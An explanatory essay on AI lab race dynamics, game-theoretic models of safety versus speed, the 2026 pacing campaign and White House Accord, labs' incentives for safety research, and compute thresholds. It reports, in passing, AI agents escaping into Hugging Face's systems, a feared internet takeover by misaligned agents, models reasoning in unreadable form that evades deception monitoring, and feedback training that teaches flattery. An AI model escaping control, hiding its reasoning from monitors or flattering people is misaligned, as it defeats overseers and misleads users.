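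When progress is unpredictable, labs that are almost level should therefore lose less by delaying, and a lab with a clear lead should lose more. The leading labs of 2026 seem closer to being level, since even OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted only about four months. The example exaggerates the difference, though, because a lab that finishes a few weeks early is unlikely to take the whole market.

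Real AI research combines both kinds of race, since past work makes a discovery more likely without guaranteeing it. Gilbert describes simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader with a lot of accumulated knowledge can ease off, while a follower spends more to catch up. Under other assumptions about how experience helps, the leader spends more, so there is no general rule about which lab would race hardest.

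### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) added the risk of disaster to the race. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first advanced AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

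A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would win anyway with probability 1/n, so the cut also costs it ε/n in extra risk. These effects balance when

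$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. They take more care when capability matters more to the outcome (a high μ), when they mind losing less and when there are fewer of them.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas when μ is 2 and e is 1.

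| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it has a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Suppose the best team leads by 0.3 and both teams know it. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the other team could overtake it by dropping almost all precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't adjust this way, so it chooses one moderate level of safety.

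There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and teams don't much mind losing. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case where nobody knows anything. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Scaling laws have since given labs a much better idea of what they can achieve. If progress came to depend on new ideas, labs would again know less about their own prospects, which in this model would make them more careful.

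People seem to take risks when they fear losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and immediately paid more, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early choices, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and participants' general attitude to risk all contributed to unsafe choices. But each participant's unsafe choices put only that participant at risk, so the experiment does not test how people behave when one competitor's recklessness endangers everyone.

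### Labs that react to each other

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety once. Real labs can change course every month and respond to what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability A is the total of its past speeds. Meanwhile, safety knowledge X advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. The danger depends on D, the distance between the leading firm's capability and X:

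$$\lambda(D) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D \le 0 \\ \lambda_0 + \phi(D) & \text{if } D > 0 \end{cases}$$

Here λ is the rate at which a disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike. It is zero as long as neither firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Once either firm's capability is ahead, λ equals λ₀ plus an amount φ(D) that never falls as the gap widens.

Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate

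$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where A_j is its rival's capability and α is larger than β. A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

What the firms do depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha$$

The hazard can rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from a safe start equally profitable.

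To illustrate the cutoffs with invented numbers, suppose that a year at full speed multiplies a firm's own profits by about 1.5 (α = 0.4) and cuts its rival's by about a quarter (β = 0.3), and that safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5). The cutoffs are then 5% and 20% a year.

- **Below 5%, the firms race.** Compared with keeping to the speed of safety knowledge, racing together raises each firm's profits by about 5% a year, which is more than the danger costs it.
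- **Between 5% and 20%, they may race or pace.** Both would be better off pacing, but a firm that slowed down while its rival kept racing would give up about 20% a year in relative profits. Each therefore does what it expects the other to do.
- **Above 20%, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.** Even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down at least briefly.

A hazard that firms accept could still be terrible for everyone else. At a hazard of 4% a year, these firms would race even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be 33%. The model includes only the firms' lost profits, so firms that also cared about the wider harm would be more willing to pace. If safety knowledge is already too far behind, however, the leader may prefer to keep racing even when the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

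Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that each firm sees its rival's models only when they are released, after a lag L. A firm that secretly raced while its rival kept to the agreed pace would gain a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival could react, and would keep it. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, their formula implies that firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 40 months if the hazard is 10% a year. If the hazard is 6% a year, the limit is about 8 months. They suggested that outside evaluators such as METR could help by reporting on internal models before release.

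This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose only once. A team in that model that learns it has a close rival can respond only by choosing less safety. In the later model, firms choose repeatedly, so they can also use what they learn to reward restraint, by slowing down for as long as their rival does. Repeated choice is much closer to how labs operate, so the later model is probably the better guide for labs that are trying to pace. *Racing to the Precipice* may better describe a final sprint, when one lab expects to win before anyone can respond.

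More information does not always help, even when firms choose repeatedly. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that can stop only permanently and may suspect that their rival will never stop. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm has more reason to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

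### The pacing campaign and the White House Accord

Lab leaders had described this problem before the campaign for slower development began. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

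By September, Amodei had become convinced that labs had to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn how things go wrong by studying them.

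His plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators continuing access, as Anthropic has since begun to do with METR. Labs in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which would need government support because of legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take alone.

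*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development. Some critics suspected that government intervention would mainly protect existing companies from competition. The international step also had an unpromising start. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

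On 29 September, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and let an independent committee of its board review the results. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, although the labs had endorsed a slower pace less than three weeks earlier.

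### How much a common rule could slow the race

Gan modelled three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. A faster lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also adds to the risk of a catastrophe in which every lab would lose everything.

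| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | Not given | 53.6% |
| One lab adopts the common-rule pace alone | 35% at each rival | Not given | 57% |
| A common rule limits all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule that may cost at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

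In all but the second row, labs use 5% of their compute for safety. Raising this to 25% reduces risk less than it could, because labs respond by moving even more compute into capability research. Under a common rule, the same increase would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. Gan therefore thinks the accord could reduce risk but would not slow the race. Its audits may lead to more safety work, but each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

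To see why labs race, consider what one more month of delay must achieve before a lab will accept it. Gan calls this the hurdle and measures it as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added up over the whole period. Labs that all follow a common rule accept the month if it lowers the hazard by r, their monthly discount rate. A racing lab demands

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning. With Gan's figures, r is 0.25% and the racing hurdle is 8.3%, which is 33 times as high. Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting and 0.5 from the hazard externality, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

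Labs would also slow to the common-rule pace if each published every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, since any discovery would make every lab's models more capable. Gan points out that labs publish far less openly than this. They publish late and keep some findings private, and publishing everything would benefit their foreign rivals.

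These numbers are a scenario's assumptions and the results that follow from them, not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend 50% of their compute on capability research and chose κ to produce that result, so we can't use the model to infer how hard labs are racing now. When the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains a smaller part of the difference.

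The benefit of delay also depends on how much protection safety research provides. The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that nobody has measured this. If labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only lengthen their exposure to danger. The model also leaves out the income labs earn from customers along the way, and its common rule almost stops capability research, which no government has proposed. The row with a 12-month limit is therefore more realistic than the row with a 69-month limit.

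### What idea-led progress would change

None of these papers models a shift from scaling to new ideas. The following is an inference from them that uses Gan's racing labs to represent a race based on scale.

**Extra effort would probably do less to improve a lab's chance of winning.** A lab that doubles its spending on a known method can expect to finish sooner, but if it is searching for a new method, it may still lose to a lucky rival. In Gan's model, this weaker link between effort and winning means a lower κ, which slows the race.

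**The prize for a breakthrough may grow.** A lab that keeps an important method secret could get further ahead than one that finishes the same training run earlier than its rivals. This would raise π and speed up the race. But if methods leak within months, as they often have, the prize could shrink.

**More labs may enter.** If a small team can win with a good idea, investors have reason to back more teams. This seems to have begun with the neolabs. As the number of labs (N) grows, each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates.

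Gan's formula can combine these changes. The table starts from the three racing labs, with a hurdle of 8.3%, and halves how much arriving early raises the chance of winning. It then doubles the prize, adds two labs, or does both. The risks in the last column are approximate because they come from cases Gan calculated with similar hurdles.

| Change from the original race | Hurdle | Chance of catastrophe |
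|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 75% |
| Arriving early matters half as much | 4.5% | 49% |
| The same, and the prize doubles | 5.8% | 53–66% |
| The same, and there are five labs instead of three | 6.9% | About 66% |
| All three changes | 9.4% | 79–81% |

If success depends more on luck, labs race more slowly even if either the prize or the number of labs grows by this much. If both do, labs race faster than before. The effect of arriving early would then have to fall by about 57%, rather than 50%, to keep the hurdle at its original level.

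In theory, new entrants could make individual labs race harder or slow down, depending on the model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among competing firms and finds that more firms shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. But when Gan assumes that each new lab adds a fixed danger of its own, rather than taking a share of a fixed total, individual labs may slow down as their number grows. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

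**Rivals would see less of each other's progress.** Outsiders can often find out about a new data centre, but an idea can stay inside a lab until it appears in a product. If labs weren't trying to coordinate their pace, this secrecy could make them somewhat more careful, as it does in *Racing to the Precipice*. But the leading labs say they want to slow down together, so the greater danger is probably that none of them could tell whether the others were slowing down.

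A hidden breakthrough would be worse for pacing than hidden scaling. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats can gain only as much capability as full-speed development allows before its rival finds out. A discovery could give a lab several years of progress in a few months, which would make cheating more tempting and leave the rival less able to respond.

A common rule would also be harder to write. Gan's rule limits the share of compute that goes to capability research, which inspectors could at least try to measure. If new ideas replaced compute, a lab could obey the limit and still advance quickly. Inspectors would then have to monitor research results, which labs are much more reluctant to reveal than the number of chips they use.

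How these effects combine depends on how ideas and compute are related. If new ideas are useful only in very large training runs, few new labs can enter and rivals can still see much of what is happening, so more luck in discovery would probably slow the race. If ideas replace compute, more labs can enter and progress becomes harder to observe, so the race could easily speed up. If AI agents produce the ideas, a lab can again buy fairly reliable progress with more compute. Arriving early would then matter at least as much as it did under scaling, because the winner's better models would also help it make the next discovery.

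## What AI labs gain from safety research

A lab that slows down for safety may fall behind its rivals, but it can also benefit from safety research. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell. As with other research, how much a lab is willing to spend on safety research depends partly on how much of the value it can keep.

### Benefits to the lab and to others

| Benefit to the lab | Example | Who else benefits |
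|---|---|---|
| A more useful product | A model invents fewer facts | Customers, and rivals that learn the method |
| Customers' trust | A bank lets the model handle private records | Rivals, if customers come to trust AI in general |
| Fewer accidents and lawsuits | An AI agent does not delete a client's files | People the accident would have harmed |
| Lighter regulation | A lab's good record makes strict new rules less likely | Rivals, which avoid the same rules |
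| Recruitment | Researchers who worry about AI's dangers agree to join | Hardly anyone |

Small, frequent failures probably matter most for sales. Businesses are reluctant to rely on a model that makes things up or obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page (an attack called prompt injection). Under the heading "Safety leads to sales", Fortune connects Anthropic's research on such problems with the needs of Anthropic's business customers.

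In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that competition gives labs a strong reason to prevent ordinary accidents but little reason to prevent rare disasters. Customers can't easily see that a lab has reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, so the lab gains few sales from doing so.

The threat of lawsuits only partly fills this gap, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a lab has assets of $500 billion and runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cause $10 trillion of damage. Halving the risk would save society $50 billion on average but would save the lab only $2.5 billion. The lab would therefore have no financial reason to spend $5 billion on doing so, even if courts always took everything it owned. Insurance may not cover the rest. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry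 might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Why labs may do too little exploratory safety research

Some safety research makes small improvements to established techniques. Other work is more exploratory, such as looking for a way to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Trout thinks labs are likely to do too little exploratory work because most of the cost comes before anyone knows whether the research will succeed, and other labs can use the results for free.

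Suppose an exploratory project costs $200 million and would save each of four labs $80 million in accidents and lost business. Together the labs would save $320 million, but any lab that paid for the project alone would lose $120 million. If one lab had three quarters of the market and so would save $240 million, it would pay for the project itself. New competitors could therefore reduce exploratory safety research, even if they cared about safety as much as the older labs.

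Labs also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the whole American nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. A lab that prevents a comparable AI accident protects its rivals too, and a careless lab benefits from the good reputation of the others.

Trout's evidence that labs neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive but limited. It includes reports of rushed tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research deserved higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased AI, which Trout takes as a sign that research on catastrophic risks especially lacks support. However, the survey measures experts' opinions rather than labs' spending.

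Trout proposes that labs be required to insure against catastrophes, perhaps through an insurer they own together. That insurer could pay for research that helps all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which is a reason for some caution, though the company did not fund the paper. Insurers would also have little reason to fund a speculative new way of building AI that none of their customers uses, and this gap in the proposal matters if progress depends on new ideas.

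Labs could also pool their resources. Felstead suggests that they share compute for safety work, tell each other about near misses and jointly build models for testing safety methods. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Standards could stop a lab from saving money by doing less safety work than its rivals, but would not necessarily fund exploratory research.

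### How competition and bargaining affect safety spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and each firm decides whether to add safety training of its own. Finally, the firms compete for customers.

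A firm's cost per unit of output is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the fraction is the added cost of safety accidents. The firm trains on k safety examples and the provider on n. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's examples fit the firm's business less well than the firm's own, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If an example costs the firm λ and each unit of added cost lowers its profits by A, the firm wants the total amount of safety training to be

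$$k + n^{\rho} = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Suppose a travel agency trains its chatbot on safety examples that cost $10 each, and its accident losses are $1 billion divided by the effective number of examples. The agency minimizes its combined costs and losses with 10,000 examples, which cost $100,000 and leave $100,000 of losses. If the provider's training is already worth 4,000 examples, the agency adds only 6,000. It saves $40,000, but its chatbot is no safer because the effective total is still 10,000.

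With ten such agencies, the provider's training saves $400,000. A provider with half the bargaining power, charging a fixed subscription, would recover $200,000 of this through higher fees. It would therefore not do the training if it cost $300,000, even though the industry as a whole would gain. Tsoy's main result about providers is that they may underinvest in this way because they can't charge for all the value their safety work creates.

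Competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. By Tsoy's formulas, three travel agencies with fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) would each aim for about 53% more safety training than the amount that maximises their joint profits. But competition also reduces the money each firm has at stake. With six agencies in the same market, each would aim for 18% less training than with three.

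Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, though very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market or discourage firms from using AI. The model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful. It also has only one provider, so it doesn't cover how competition between OpenAI and Anthropic affects their safety spending.

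In an industry driven by new ideas, a lab's bargaining power could affect how much it gains from making its model reliable. A lab with a method nobody else had could charge its customers more, and would keep more of the value of that reliability. It would keep less if the method leaked and customers could easily switch to another lab.

### When safety research improves capabilities

Safety research can also lead to more capable models. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training rewards the first model for outputs that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted a way to give an AI system goals that are hard to write down, and used about 900 human comparisons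 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-3 in 2022. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Even for the full-sized model, the additional training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The technique later helped make ChatGPT a success, and OpenAI's competitors adopted it too.

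Interpretability research has had smaller benefits of this kind. In 2022, Anthropic researchers studied "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. Later that year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used tasks based on this ability to find out why a rival type of network did worse than the Transformer at language, then designed a better version of the rival. The new version did not replace the Transformer, but the research shows how understanding one network can help people invent another.

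If labs needed new ideas more than additional compute, discoveries about how models work would be worth more to them, and they might hire more people to look for them. They would also have more reason to keep the results secret, and they would favour the safety research most likely to improve their products, which may not be the research that best reduces serious risks. For instance, human feedback can teach a model to be helpful, but it can also teach the model to say what people like to hear.

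### When new methods make safety research obsolete

A new training method could also make some existing safety research useless. Many labs now look for signs of deception in a model's written reasoning. In 2025, researchers from several labs and universities warned that this might stop working, because future models could reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. Researchers at Meta had already trained a small model to reason this way in 2024.

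Suppose a safety technique saves a lab v dollars a year until a new method makes it obsolete. If this happens at an average rate of δ times a year and the lab discounts future savings at a rate r, the technique is worth

$$\frac{v}{r + \delta}$$

The table shows the results, using a 10% discount rate, for a technique that costs $100 million to develop and saves $30 million a year.

| A new method makes the technique obsolete, on average | Value of the technique | Other benefits needed to justify the cost |
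|---|---|---|
| After 20 years | $200 million | None |
| After 5 years | $100 million | None |
| After 2 years | $50 million | $50 million |
| After 1 year | $27 million | $73 million |

A lab that expected a major new method every two years would therefore not develop the technique for its safety benefits alone. It might still develop it if the research were likely to produce $50 million worth of ideas for better models. Idea-led progress could increase spending on research into how models learn while reducing spending on safeguards for one kind of model.

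Some safety knowledge lasts longer. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may still work on a model with a completely different architecture, because the test depends only on the model's answers. The Transformer has also lasted since 2017. Even many new ideas in AI might not make much safety research obsolete, if most of them improve the Transformer without changing its basic design.

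### What labs spend on safety

The best-known public commitment to safety research is OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of its existing compute over four years to its superalignment team, which Sutskever and Leike led. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team never received that much, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its compute would have shrunk quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the researcher Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, 20% of its mid-2023 compute would have been about 0.7% of the total three years later.

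Anthropic has published a more recent estimate, that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute during 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). By You's count, the company spent nearly $10 billion in total on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If about half of that went to research and the July week was typical, safety work would have used roughly $300 million of compute that quarter.

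This is a large sum, but the percentage covers only one week and comes from the company. It leaves out salaries, time set aside for tests and the cost of delayed releases. A lab could also raise its percentage by changing what it counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary between safety and capability work is too fuzzy for an exact measure. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, so that a lab could not escape a limit by renaming its projects. Training on human feedback is an obvious example, since it makes models both better behaved and more useful.

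Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans for outside evaluators to work inside the company and monitor measures such as its allocation of compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want all AI companies to publish such figures regularly and have an independent auditor check them. Their format has separate categories for capability research, other research, and the filters that screen customers' requests. It would make labs much easier to compare, though it would not show whether their safety research was any good.

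A lab that wanted to use more compute for safety research could take it from capability research or from serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice. In one scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. In another, where the starting risk is lower, it reduces the chance from 25% to 14%.

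Gan also finds that, under the simple rules tested, committing compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside. The exception is safety research that also makes models more capable, which is the kind labs would have most reason to fund if ideas became scarce.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic warns that any safety incident, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage the company (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason both to prevent incidents and to keep them from becoming public.

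Openness can also put a lab at a disadvantage. Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny, and might impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". If a lab learns that disclosing dangers brings more trouble than hiding them, it has less reason to look for them.

Anthropic has also lost business by limiting how customers use its models. Nolan recounts that the company refused to let the US government use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. The company warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay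 purchases or not buy at all. The dispute concerned permitted uses rather than safety research, but it shows that a reputation for caution can drive customers away as well as attract them.

The filing also helps explain why Anthropic wants common rules. The company said the industry-wide standards it supports could affect when it releases models and slow its growth. But Anthropic would lose fewer customers if the standards also slowed its rivals than if it slowed down alone. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understates in the filing how much it would give up for safety. A company trying to sell shares has good reason to do so, so the filing is weak evidence of what its leaders would do in a crisis.

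Anthropic's directors may have more freedom to spend money on safety than those of an ordinary company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and can generally choose most of its board. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and the company also warned in the filing that misaligned models could undermine that work. Automation could make safety research much cheaper, but a lab would need some way to check the results without relying on the same models.

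### DuPont and bladder cancer

Other companies have employed scientists to study the dangers of their own products. In the early 1930s, DuPont's doctors found bladder cancer among workers at its dye factory in New Jersey. The company opened the Haskell Laboratory of Industrial Toxicology in 1935 and hired Wilhelm Hueper, a pathologist who had warned it about the danger.

Hueper and his colleagues gave dogs beta-naphthylamine, a chemical used to make dyes, and the dogs developed bladder tumours. This was strong evidence about the cause, because earlier experiments on other animals had failed to reproduce the disease. DuPont had already dismissed Hueper when it let them publish the results in 1938. By his own account, he had lost access to the factory after telling the company's owners that managers had cleaned part of it for his visit, and DuPont later objected when he tried to publish more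 of his work.

In response to the research, DuPont examined workers regularly and tried to reduce their exposure to beta-naphthylamine. But it continued to make the chemical until 1955, and by the 1980s more than 300 workers from the factory had developed bladder cancer.

The Haskell Laboratory kept operating for decades after Hueper left, so DuPont had not simply lost interest in studying hazards. In 1961, DuPont's toxicologists found that a chemical used to make Teflon, now known as PFOA, enlarged the livers of rats. DuPont went on using PFOA for about fifty years. In 2005, it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle US government claims that it had failed to report what it knew about the risks.

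DuPont's response to ozone depletion shows how much regulation can matter. The company made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which scientists suspected of damaging the ozone layer. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, largely stopped around 1980 when new American rules seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. By 1988, DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes, and after further evidence of ozone loss that year, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

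### Exxon's climate research

Exxon scientist James Black told the company's senior managers in 1977 that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. From 1979 to 1982, Exxon used instruments on an oil tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the ocean, and its scientists later built climate models with university researchers.

According to documents published by Inside Climate News in 2015, Exxon's research managers thought good science would give the company more influence over future regulation. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade on average, close to what later happened.

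Exxon let its scientists publish many of their findings, but it ended the tanker project in 1982 in favour of cheaper computer modelling, and cut its climate research further as falling oil prices reduced its income. The research had some influence on business decisions. For example, Exxon studied how to bury the carbon dioxide from a huge gas field near Indonesia. But the research did not lead the company to move away from oil.

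Exxon later helped fund groups that opposed limits on emissions. In 2017, Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared company documents that took a position on whether people were causing climate change. About 80% of the internal documents and scientific papers accepted that they were, but 81% of the newspaper advertorials expressed doubt. ExxonMobil says its critics have quoted its documents selectively.

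DuPont and Exxon both had scientists who could identify a serious hazard, but the managers who decided how to respond would have had to give up profitable products to address it. These cases are well known because they went badly. Companies that find a hazard and quietly fix it are sued and studied less often, so we can't tell from these two cases how often research leads to action.

AI labs may learn about some hazards much sooner. Bladder cancer can take decades to appear, while a lab can see its agents misbehave within hours. OpenAI paused some of its development in 2026, the same year its agents broke into Hugging Face. But if researchers predict a danger that will appear only in a much more capable model, managers will have to decide whether to give up revenue because of a forecast, a choice Exxon's managers also faced.

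## Planning safety work when progress is hard to forecast

A lab can prepare for a danger more easily when its researchers can predict roughly when it will arrive. Scaling laws allow such forecasts, and companies and governments built their early safety rules around training compute. A major discovery could undermine those rules by giving a model new abilities without a matching increase in compute.

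### Safety tests tied to compute

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It listed dangerous abilities that future models might have and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the amount of compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It also promised to test every three months, in case better fine-tuning or tools had made a model more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar plans, with tests at twofold and sixfold increases respectively.

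A lab can schedule such tests in advance. Suppose its last tested model used 6.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its next will use 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, with the same methods. Tests at each fourfold increase in compute would fall on day 25 and day 100, so the lab knows before training starts when its testers will be busy and when it might need new safeguards.

Anthropic also wanted a margin for error, so it aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning when a model had about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A fourfold increase fits within that margin, but a discovery worth a tenfold increase would exceed it. A lab whose last model was just below the warning level could find its next one at about 1.7 times the dangerous level.

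Governments used compute in much the same way. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which it may know before training begins.

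President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and data centres that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% of its maximum speed, such a data centre would take about 29 days to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials could learn about the data centre long before anyone used it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

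Caputo thinks this approach had advantages while labs were scaling up pretraining. Regulators could track chips and energy, predict roughly how capable the next models would be, and concentrate on a few large companies that could afford to comply.

### A tenfold gain in efficiency

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, well above the EU threshold. If a new method can produce a model with the same abilities, including any dangerous ones, with a tenth of the compute, that model takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls below the threshold. Many more companies can also afford to train one.

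Something like this has already happened. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1. Its base model uses about 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

Effective compute deals with part of the problem, because the old and new models in the example would have the same value. But a lab can calculate it only after measuring how much the new method helps, and outsiders can't calculate it without knowing about the method.

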